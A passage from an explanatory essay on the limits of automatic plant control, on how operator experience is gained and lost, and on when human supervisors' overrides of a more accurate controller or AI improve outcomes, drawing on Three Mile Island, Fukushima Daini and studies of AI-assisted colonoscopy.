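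The calculation depends on each response producing a different result for each disturbance, but some responses produce much the same result for many disturbances. A large buffer tank evens out many different fluctuations in the feed, and a trip causes a shutdown whatever triggered it. A plant's safety system can therefore protect against many faults with very few actions, provided that a shutdown is acceptable.

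### Limits of information

A controller can choose the right response only if it can tell which one the situation requires. Suppose a reactor packed with catalyst has thermometers only at the inlet and outlet, and a certain set of readings means normal operation nine times out of ten and a dangerous hot spot in the middle of the bed the tenth time. Every controller that relies on these readings has to treat all ten cases alike.

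Good reasoning still matters here because it determines which mistake to risk. If there is a hot spot one time in ten, ignoring it causes a loss of 50 units, and cutting the feed needlessly causes a loss of 1, then the average loss is 5 units for always continuing and 0.9 for always cutting. A sensible controller therefore cuts the feed every time and is wrong nine times out of ten, and a more intelligent one would make the same choice and be wrong equally often.

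Reasoning can reveal a hidden condition when that condition affects a reading. Ashby recalled how Leverrier and Adams found Neptune with pencil and paper, by working out what could be disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Similarly, a controller can estimate the deposits in a cooling jacket from the water's flow and temperature rise. But it cannot infer a hot spot that affects none of its readings.

The controller's model can also become wrong. Suppose that in the model, opening the cooling valve by 1 percentage point lowers the temperature by 0.5 °C, but deposits have reduced the true effect to 0.25 °C. During steady operation the valve hardly moves. A movement of 0.2 points would lower the temperature by 0.05 °C instead of the expected 0.1 °C, a difference too small to detect reliably with a thermometer whose readings fluctuate by 0.2 °C. A deliberate movement of 2 points would lower it by 0.5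 °C instead of 1 °C, which is much easier to detect. The controller therefore has to disturb the process to learn about it, and the plant's operators may not want it to do so.

Serious accidents happen too rarely to provide enough data of any kind. If a certain accident happens once in 1,000 years of operation, someone who works at one plant for 30 years has a 3 percent chance of seeing it. A record without accidents is also weak evidence. After 100 years without the accident, one can say with 95 percent confidence only that it happens less often than about once in 33 years. Showing with the same confidence that it happens less than once in 1,000 years takes 3,000 years of operation without one, or 30 years at 100 similar plants.

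Engineers therefore calculate small risks from the failure rates of parts. Stein wrote that even the best electronic equipment of his day failed once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, so aircraft carried several control channels and followed the majority. If each of three channels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that two or more fail is about 3 in a million. As with alarms that share a sensor, a common fault defeats this protection. If a design error shared by all three channels has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in that hour, it is about three times as likely as separate failures in two or more channels. Neither a person nor a machine could learn the chance of such an error from a few thousand hours of experience.

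### What can move the limits

Reasoning, simulation and new equipment each help with some of these limits:

| Limit | Better reasoning | Simulation | New sensors or equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead time | Allows for corrections already on their way | Tests the timing safely | Gives earlier warning, or shortens the delay |
| Bode's trade | Puts the amplification where it does least harm | Shows the penalty before anyone builds the system | Widens the available bandwidth |
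| Too little force | Acts before the point of no return | Helps to locate that point | Adds stronger or faster actuators |
| Too few responses | Finds useful combinations | Tries them out | Adds responses |
| Unmeasured states | Infers those that affect some reading | Shows which states look alike | Measures them |
| Outdated model | Notices the mismatch and plans a test | Little, since the simulator may share the error | Provides better data for correcting it |
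| Rare accidents | Learns from near misses and from physics | Gives practice on faults that somebody foresaw | Detects early signs |

Reasoning and simulation can help within minutes if the controller already has the data. New equipment usually has to wait for a maintenance shutdown, so during an emergency even an intelligent controller can only make the best use of the pipes, valves and sensors the plant already has. An intelligent designer can replace them over several years.

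None of these limits alone favours humans. A supervisor faces the same dead time as the controller and also needs time to react. A person with the same readings cannot distinguish two conditions that the machine cannot, and sees few of the rare accidents in one career. A supervisor would have an advantage only by having something the controller lacks, such as knowledge of a condition that no instrument measures or access to a hand valve outside the control system.

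### How much more intelligence would help

Researchers and forecasters disagree about how important such limits will be as AI improves. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that people should ask how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and over what period. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, listed five factors that can hold intelligence back:

- The speed of the outside world: experiments, machines and people take time to respond.
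- The need for data: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity: some systems are chaotic, so small errors in measurement grow until prediction fails.
- Constraints from humans: laws, habits and the duty not to harm people.
- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light.

Dead time belongs under the first heading, and missing sensors and rare accidents under the second. The third can severely limit how far ahead a controller can forecast. If an error of 0.01 °C doubles every 10 minutes, it reaches 1 °C after 66 minutes. A thermometer ten times as accurate extends the forecast by only 33 minutes. Most plants in steady operation are easier to forecast, because each new measurement corrects the forecast before the error has grown.

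The pressure emergency described earlier gives one answer to Amodei's question. It took 82 minutes to bring under control, including 40 for diagnosis. A controller that diagnosed the fault instantly would cut the total to 42. If it also noticed the fault and acted instantly, the pressure would still take 30 minutes to stop rising. Improving diagnosis therefore helps a great deal at first, but hardly at all once diagnosis takes only seconds.

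Amodei expects other factors to limit intelligence at first, but he thinks intelligence will make it increasingly possible to work around them, except for physical laws. His best evidence comes from biology, where he argues that a few new tools and techniques have driven much of the progress. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone realized it could be used to edit genes, though they had the necessary facts.

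The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) are more sceptical in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world profoundly but over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and they reject the idea that AI is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They argue, in part, that some tasks contain uncertainty that no amount of intelligence can remove. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A critic, writing in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, expects both predictions to prove wrong.

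The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a decade, objects to the whole approach. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting systems will make calculations about what AI cannot do irrelevant. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), which the two camps later wrote together, says that AI will remain a normal technology until it reaches "strong AGI", meaning very broadly capable artificial general intelligence. The camps still disagreed about what would follow. Amodei also expects self-improvement, but thinks that its effects outside AI will eventually be limited by the factors on his list.

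The self-improvement argument works against claims based on what present systems do badly. A later language model may correctly diagnose a sticking valve that today's model misdiagnoses. The argument doesn't work against the dead-time bound, which already assumes a perfect, instantaneous decision. Greater intelligence could help there only by changing the plant's design, since a more capable engineer might shorten the pipe or find a faster way to cool the reactor.

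A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone can be confident that a given bottleneck cannot be sped up or avoided, when AI might apply more intellectual labour to it than civilization has ever spent on any topic. Nobody can be confident of that for most practical bottlenecks. A proof such as Bode's rules out only the workarounds that satisfy its assumptions, and Grauer's finding about the X-29 shows that an expert can easily mistake a quantity that good design can change for one fixed by the hardware.

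Narayanan and Kapoor's point about irreducible uncertainty does not show that people are already close to the limit. According to Noahpinion, the AI researcher François Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further work adds little once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He accepts that people have not quite reached that point, and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and memory.

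How close control already is to the limit differs from one process to another, and engineers can often measure it. If the drifting reactor's present controller lets the temperature rise by 1.1 °C, the most intelligent replacement could reduce that rise by at most 0.1 °C without a change to the plant. If the present controller lets it rise by 4 °C, a better one could reduce the rise much more. The steam savings reported for the distillation column in Japan suggest that manual control there had been far from the limit.

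## What experienced operators know, and whether they can keep it

Operator experience, the skill and knowledge people gain by running a particular process and seeing the results, may give a supervisor something the controller lacks. Some parts of that experience are easier for people to lose than others, and some would be easier for a machine to acquire.

### Four kinds of experience

Operators who control a process by hand learn how far to move a valve and how long to wait. Bainbridge cites several studies of operators making a step change, such as moving a temperature to a new level. Experienced operators made as few adjustments as possible, and the process moved smoothly and quickly to the new level, while with inexperienced operators it oscillated around the target.

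Suppose closing a reactor's cooling valve by 1 percentage point eventually raises the temperature by 0.5 °C, after a dead time of 2 minutes. An experienced operator who wants an extra 5 °C closes the valve by 10 points and waits. A novice does the same, sees no change after a minute and closes it by another 10. The temperature is now heading for 10 °C above its starting point, and the novice has to open the valve again, perhaps too far. A well-tuned controller avoids this mistake, so an operator's timing and feel matter mainly when the controller has failed.

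Operators also keep a mental picture of what the process is currently doing. For example, they may have worked out that a tank will be full by three o'clock, so nobody should start the second pump before then. A supervisor who has to act at once lacks most of this picture.

Long-term knowledge is about how a particular plant behaves, for example which valve sticks in cold weather. Bainbridge describes it as a set of propositions about what the process might do, from which operators work out strategies to try. They need it most when no procedure fits the situation.

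Operators know things that sensors don't pick up, such as a recent repair, a smell or the presence of a contractor on site. In *Even in autonomy, human insight remains*, Gibson (2026) quotes sales staff at the automation supplier Schneider Electric, who say that a seasoned field operator may notice an unusual vibration or slight corrosion long before a sensor raises an alarm. They give no measurements. Chemical Processing's *Tasks to Activities* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that machines can take over any sensory task of a field operator, including feeling for vibration, smelling for leaks and listening for bubbles collapsing in a pump.

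A vibration sensor on every pump could replace an operator's hand on the casing. Other facts are harder to measure. Suppose nine in ten odd level readings reflect a real change in the level and one in ten comes from a faulty instrument. An operator knows that a technician replaced this instrument yesterday, which multiplies the odds of a fault by 20. The odds shift from 9 to 1 in favour of a real change to 20 to 9 in favour of a fault. A controller that could read the maintenance log would reach the same conclusion if somebody had recorded the job.

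### Experience and theory

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed a theory of how to play games against a perfect opponent. Wiener thought a realistic theory had to account for experience, because real opponents have habits and weaknesses. He cited Nelson, who was bold against inexperienced navies, and Napoleon, who exploited the rigidity of the Austrian commander Wurmser in Italy.

Engineers' models of a plant usually describe the equipment as designed, but the operator may be dealing with a heat exchanger that has never met its specification.

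However, Wiener's argument supports the value of experience in general, not just human experience. He was thinking of a record of earlier contests, including ones between other players, and he expected machines to learn from such records too.

### When an operator's intuition deserves trust

Twenty years in a control room do not guarantee good judgement. Two psychologists with opposite reputations tried to establish when experience produces it. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, and Gary Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree on many issues and found that they agreed on most. According to Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue brings back something stored in memory. It develops only under two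 conditions:

- The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues to what is happening or about to happen.
- The person has had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is rapid and unambiguous.

A nurse who senses that a newborn is developing an infection may be responding to signs that reliably predict infection and that the nurse has had the chance to learn. A trader who senses that a share will rise has no such reliable signs, because if public information could reliably predict the rise, the price would already reflect it. The trader may feel just as sure as the nurse, so Kahneman and Klein advise judging people's intuitions by the environment and their history of learning in it, rather than by their confidence.

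Most routine upsets in a plant satisfy both conditions. The same physics applies each time, and the operator sees the result of a correction within minutes or hours. An operator who sees a certain upset once a month will have seen it 240 times in 20 years.

The feedback can still mislead operators. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who was good at predicting which patients would get typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them himself. An operator who cuts the feed whenever a certain alarm sounds could make a milder version of this mistake, because the plant recovers each time and the operator never learns that it would have recovered anyway.

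A once-in-a-career accident obeys the same physics as a routine upset, so the environment is still regular, but nobody has had practice with it. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a firefighter in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. They use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are expert in some of their tasks but not in others, such as weather forecasters, who predict temperature better than hail. People find it hard to tell which tasks fall outside their own expertise.

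Experience with routine upsets can still help in a rare accident. Kahneman and Klein count recognizing that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise. An operator who knows the plant's normal behavior well may notice that something is new without knowing what it is, which is a good reason to stop relying on habit.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor of Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve had opened to reduce the pressure, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent.

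No instrument measured the water level in the reactor. Operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank with a cushion of steam at the top. In normal operation, a high level in this tank means the reactor has plenty of water. But with the relief valve at the top of the tank stuck open, water surged up into the tank while steam formed elsewhere in the cooling system, so the tank's level rose as the reactor lost water.

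Emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water. The operators' training had taught them not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure is hard to control without the steam cushion. They therefore turned off one emergency pump and throttled another. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, and about half of the reactor core melted.

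The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. But the commission also found serious faults in the operators' preparation. They faced a rising pressurizer level together with falling pressure, a combination the training simulator could not reproduce. Their experience of the plant also misled them. The pipe downstream of the relief valve was hot, a sign that the valve was open, but the operators were used to high readings because a valve there had been leaking slightly before the accident.

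The operators met Kahneman and Klein's conditions because they had learned a valid cue through plenty of practice. The pressurizer level had always been a good guide to the amount of water in the reactor. But they had no practice with the one kind of leak that reversed this relationship, and the reading gave no sign that the rule no longer applied. A controller programmed with the same rule would have made the same mistake.

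The knowledge they needed did exist. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was at low power, and they found the leak in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors recommended new instructions for operators, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

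### Fukushima Daini

Fukushima Daini is a nuclear plant down the coast from Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. Daini's four reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then flooded the seawater pumps that cooled three of them. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so the staff had to restore this cooling within days.

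The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, later described how the operators did it. They kept the reactors covered with water, partly with a system that normally supplied water for other purposes. The superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, sent teams on foot into the flooded buildings to find out which equipment still worked. He ordered replacement motors and mobile generators. When the pressure in the first reactor's containment began to rise fastest, he changed the order of the repairs.

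About 200 people then laid some 9 kilometres of heavy cable, largely by hand, in little more than a day. Cooling resumed at the first of the three reactors early on 14 March, and by the next morning all four were cold and stable.

Nobody at Daini had practised for this, so the staff succeeded by reasoning their way to a plan rather than by recognizing a familiar pattern. They drew on long-term knowledge of where the power supplies were and which pumps could substitute for others, and they collected facts that no working instrument could provide. Bainbridge had written that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Daini's staff were under great pressure, but they had more than two days, while the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency pumps within minutes.

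Daini was also luckier than Daiichi, so its better outcome does not show that its staff were more skilled. One of its outside power lines survived, which kept the instruments and lights working in its control rooms, while most of Daiichi's reactors lost nearly all power. Daini still shows how much people can achieve when they know a plant, have physical access to it and have enough time. People would still have had to carry the cables even if a computer had helped to plan the routes.

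### How automation erodes experience

Bainbridge gave separate reasons why operators lose manual skill and knowledge of the process. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the fine judgement of how large an adjustment to make and when. An operator who was once experienced may no longer be after years of watching an automated process.

When such an operator takes over, they may set the process swinging. It is then hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from the operator's clumsy corrections, and counteracting the swings adds to the work. If the operator is taking over, something has probably already gone wrong, so the task calls for more skill than usual.

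Knowledge fades too, because how easily people recall something depends on how often they use it. Bainbridge asks readers to think of a school subject they once passed an exam in and have not thought about since. People also develop knowledge of a process only by using what they know and seeing whether it works. Operators taught only in a classroom will probably understand little of the material and remember less.

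Operators can quickly lose practice once a controller handles most upsets. Suppose a plant has one upset a week and five crews, so each crew handles about 10 a year. If a new controller deals with 95 percent of them, each crew handles about one every two years. A new operator would then need 19 years to handle ten upsets, which used to take one year.

The loss of operators' skills may not be obvious at first. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of the early 1980s were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who supervised them, and that later generations would not have those skills. By this reasoning, the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

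Operators may also resent losing their skills. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She described supervision without the chance to practise as one of the worst kinds of job, both very boring and very responsible.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

A medical study estimated the possible loss of skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the doctors did on the days without it.

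Researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

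Other changes between the two periods could have affected the result, because this was not a controlled experiment. The doctors did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed capacity for other patients. The doctors may have been more hurried as a result, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The detection rate still fell after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

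Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as would be expected if chance had made those initial rates unusually high. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than the same doctors had achieved before AI was introduced. A loss of skill could explain this, but so could a change in the patients or working conditions that affected every examination.

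If the AI was the cause, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten their skills, because they still did almost half of their examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who grow used to the AI's help become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. An operator who hardly ever controls the plant by hand could become less attentive in the same way, and could also lose the skill itself.

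### Later studies

Two later studies did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, recorded how often 13 Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
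| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors performed better while using the AI, and the improvement was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, so there is no clear sign that the inexperienced doctors learned from the AI or that either group lost skill.

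Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. But their own result doesn't rule out a lasting loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The experienced doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

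In Japan, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). They analysed 4,712 patients over three years and found no decline in the rooms without AI. But doctors normally improve with practice over that time, which could hide some loss of skill. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one.

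Evidence about plant operators is weaker still. A guest on a trade podcast, Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills*, says the industry had suspected a loss of skill for one or two decades, mostly on gut feeling. Advanced process control is the industry's term for model predictive control and similar methods. Going by the title, the study found that such control can degrade skills. The guest also quotes an operator's view that it "makes good operators better and bad operators worse". If so, an average over all operators could hide much of the loss of skill among the weaker ones.

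*Combating Worldwide Effects of Automation on Workforce Competency*, from the industrial psychologists' society SIOP, also treats automation as a contributor to skill loss among petrochemical plant operators. *Exploiting Operator Training Systems in chemical plants* (2025) attributes a decline in operators' experience at the chemical company BASF to both automation and demographic shifts. These are informed opinions from people who work with operators, but a before-and-after measurement like the Polish one would be more convincing.

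### Ways to preserve experience

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. According to Chemical Processing, some companies have gone further and turned off advanced control for a week at a time. The learned controller on the Japanese distillation column cut steam use by 40 percent, so running that column by hand takes about 1.67 times as much steam. One manual week a year would therefore raise the annual steam bill by about 1.3 percent. It would keep up the operators' timing and their feel for the column, but would teach them little about emergencies, because the plant would schedule it for normal conditions.

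Operators can practise emergencies safely on simulators. Bainbridge thought that a very primitive simulator was enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that pictures of the control panel were enough for some faults. Recognizing a fault from the way readings change requires a dynamic simulator, and learning to react quickly and accurately requires a highly realistic one. BASF's simulators combine a dynamic model of the process with its control system and safety logic, and operators use them to practise procedures and handling disturbances.

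A simulator cannot include faults that nobody knows about. At Three Mile Island, the simulator also lacked a fault that had already happened elsewhere. Bainbridge concluded that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. The problem seems to persist. JPT's *Scenario-Based Virtual Plant Training Assures Emergency Response Competence*, from the petroleum industry, observes that emergency drills often emphasize following procedures and do not objectively test whether the crew can respond under realistic conditions.

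Companies can also try to record what their experts know before those experts retire. Experts often cannot say which cues they use, so asking them is not enough. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, but could not at first explain how. Researchers took the nurses through specific past cases in detail and identified a range of cues. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme for new nurses.

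A formula that records an expert's judgement can even be more accurate than the expert. Kahneman and Klein report a 1970 experiment in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from a personality test. The researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's diagnoses, then compared each formula with its clinician on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate because they removed the inconsistency of human judgement.

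The same technique could preserve an operator's knowledge of when to expect trouble from a sticking valve. The record would need updating whenever the plant changed, and it would leave out whatever the interviewers failed to ask about. Recording this knowledge would also weaken the case for a human supervisor, since the controller could use it as readily as a new operator could.

### Machines with experience of their own

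Machines may not need to learn from human experience at all, according to David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent researchers in reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that systems trained on human data are approaching the limits of that data in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that the data cannot contain discoveries people have not yet made. A machine that acts in the world and learns from the results produces new data, which improves as the machine does. They therefore expect a machine's own experience eventually to matter far more than human examples.

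One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more through trial and error. They also want machines to learn from measured consequences, not from experts' opinions of whether an action looks good, because a machine that depends on those opinions cannot discover strategies that the experts underrate. A chemical plant already measures many of the consequences, including temperatures, yields and energy use.

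Automated controllers seriously challenge the value of operator experience because they do not retire, and engineers can keep a copy of any version whose skills they want to preserve. If 100 similar plants used the same controller and shared their data, it would gain 100 years of operating experience every year, more than three human careers. A software update could have brought the lesson of Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island, but only if somebody had recognized it as a lesson.

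But Kahneman and Klein's two conditions apply to machines as well. AlphaProof could practise so much because a computer checks each proof and gives a definite verdict, and a wrong proof does no harm. Mistakes in a plant can do harm, and Silver and Sutton accept that learning from the physical world takes as long as the world takes to respond. An accident that happens once in 1,000 years of a plant's operation would be expected only about once a decade across all 100 plants. The shared controller would be more likely than any single operator to see one, but it would not get much practice.

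The four kinds of operator experience differ in how far a machine could acquire them:

| Kind of experience | How a machine could gain it | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and feel | Tuning or practice on the process | Little in normal operation |
| Picture of the current state | Continuous readings and its own records | Conditions that affect no reading |
| Long-term knowledge of the plant | Years of data, from this plant and similar ones | Faults too rare or dangerous to practise |
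| Knowledge that reaches no sensor | New sensors, maintenance records, robots, reports from staff | Whatever nobody has measured, written down or reported |

People have their clearest advantage in the last row, but it is not permanent, because each new sensor or digital work permit gives the controller a fact that only the operator knew before. The remaining facts tend to be ones that nobody thought worth recording, such as a contractor's remark that a flange was difficult to tighten. A person who hears the remark may connect it with a smell the next morning, but a controller cannot if it receives neither piece of information.

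People also have to be near the plant to gain this knowledge. A supervisor in a remote control room sees the same readings as the controller, but will hear few such remarks and can't smell a leak. If a company automates the field operators' rounds as well as the control room, its supervisors will gradually lose the experience that is hardest to give the controller.

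## Whether a human improves on a better controller

A supervisor may improve on a controller that usually makes better decisions, for example when the supervisor has just seen a leak that no instrument detects. Sheridan claimed more broadly that some combination of people and automatic machines is better than either alone. He thought it silly to treat automation and human intelligence as alternatives, as in the argument over sending astronauts or robots into space.

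Sheridan gave no data to support this. A supervisor who never intervenes leaves the controller's results unchanged, so a human and a controller together can easily do as well as the controller alone. They do better only if the human's overrides prevent more harm than they cause.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl studied a similar problem in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' predictions about people with those of simple formulas. In all of the roughly 20 studies then available, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

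Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The doctor should ignore the formula, because the injury will almost certainly keep the professor at home. The formula has no term for broken legs, which are too rare to have affected the data. Similarly, a controller may try to start a standby pump that the supervisor knows a mechanic has taken apart.

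Another psychologist, Gordon Allport, had argued in 1942 that statistics about a group do not apply to an individual. If 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent will still either reoffend or not, depending on the causes in that person's life. Today's upset likewise has its own cause, as an operator could object, but an operator who doesn't know that cause has no better guide than the statistics on past upsets.

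Later research mostly supported the formulas. In his 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5 percent of 136 studies favoured the experts. Their advantage over the experts was often modest, however. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and found that statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate in the strictest sample.

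The experts often lost despite knowing more. Bishop and Trout note that in one large review, the experts often had more information than the formulas and never had less. So extra information doesn't guarantee a better decision, although a decisive fact like the broken leg should. Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust wrote in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and so overturn more correct conclusions than wrong ones.

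These studies were mainly about predicting human behaviour, where experts may wait years to learn whether they were right. Operators get much quicker feedback on routine upsets, so their judgement may do better against a formula than those experts' did. But they can mistake a vague suspicion for a decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

### When overrides pay

Suppose a controller makes 1,000 decisions that a supervisor has time to review, and 20 of them are wrong. The supervisor catches 12 of the 20, but also overrules 3 percent of the 980 correct decisions, or about 29.

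| Controller's decision | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (20) | 8 | 12 |
| Right (980) | 951 | 29 |

This supervisor seems competent, since they recognize most of the errors and accept 97 percent of the right decisions. But right decisions are so common that most of the overrides are needless. If overriding a wrong decision always corrects it and overriding a right one always makes it wrong, the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 37, made up of the 8 errors the supervisor misses and the 29 they introduce.

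The overrides may still be worthwhile if errors are expensive. They pay if

12 × cost of an uncaught error > 29 × cost of a needless override

so an uncaught error has to cost more than about 2.5 times as much as a needless override. If an error would stop the plant for a day at a cost of $200,000, and a needless cut in production costs $10,000, the supervisor saves $2.4 million and wastes $290,000. If an error only wastes some steam and costs no more than the needless cut, the plant would do better without the overrides.

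More generally, the break-even cost ratio is

(right decisions ÷ wrong decisions) × (share of right decisions overruled ÷ share of wrong decisions caught)

or 49 × (0.03 ÷ 0.6) = 2.45 in the example. The first factor grows as the controller improves. If it makes only 2 errors in 1,000 decisions, the same supervisor catches 1.2 of them on average and needlessly overrules 30 right decisions. An error must now cost about 25 times as much as a needless override. The supervisor has become less useful without becoming any less skilled.

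#### A supervisor with their own information

Now suppose the supervisor overrules the controller only when they know a definite fact it lacks, such as the dismantled pump. They catch just 5 of the 20 errors but needlessly overrule only 2 right decisions. Wrong decisions fall from 20 to 17, and the overrides are worthwhile as long as an error does more than 0.4 times as much harm as a needless override.

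However, the restrained supervisor misses 7 errors that the more suspicious one would have caught. If an error is more than about 3.9 times as bad as a needless override, those 7 errors outweigh the 27 needless overrides avoided, and the supervisor does better to act on suspicion as well. How readily a supervisor should intervene therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as well as on how good their information is.

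#### When disasters dominate the cost

Suppose that a needless override does 1 unit of harm, as do 19 of the controller's 20 errors, but the remaining error would cause an accident that does 1,000 units. If the supervisor has a 60 percent chance of catching each error, their overrides prevent an average of 0.6 × 1,019 ≈ 611 units of harm and cause 29. Even if the chance of catching the accident were only 2 percent, and the chance for the other errors stayed at 60 percent, the overrides would prevent more harm than they cause.

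But overrides can also cause accidents, as they did at Three Mile Island, where the operators cut back the emergency pumps. If one needless override in 50 led to an accident with a loss of 1,000 units, the 29 needless overrides would add an average loss of about 590 units. That would cancel the benefit, even for the supervisor with a 60 percent chance of catching the dangerous error.

The answer therefore depends on how often supervisors prevent rare accidents and how often they cause them. A few years of records from one plant cannot establish either rate. A supervisor's success with routine errors is also poor evidence of either, because the supervisor may have had no practice with dangerous errors.

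### What happens when people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the paper uses Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A g of 0.5 means one group scored half a standard deviation higher.

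Combinations of a person and an AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64. But their measured performance was on average worse than that of whichever of the two was better alone, with a g of −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). That baseline may be slightly too high, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be the one that had better luck.

The average combines two very different results. The combination outperformed both people and the AI when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The second result is the relevant one for someone supervising a better controller.

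Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference. The participants came from the same pool, and the AI was equally accurate in both tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people would have got 4 more answers in 100 right by accepting every AI prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognizing when to trust the AI. This would explain both results, but the analysis did not test it.

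In more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI advised and a person made the final decision. A plant controller instead acts unless the supervisor intervenes, and most of its decisions go ahead without review. The supervisor might therefore overturn fewer right decisions than the participants did, but also catch fewer wrong ones. The participants in the hotel task saw the review, the AI's prediction and, in some cases, a description of how accurate the AI was on reviews of that type. They were given no fact about the particular review that the AI lacked, comparable to the broken leg.

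Most of the experiments used a single measure such as accuracy, and an average score can't show whether people reduce the number of rare but very serious errors. The researchers point out that if they do, it may be worth including them even when the AI is more accurate on average.

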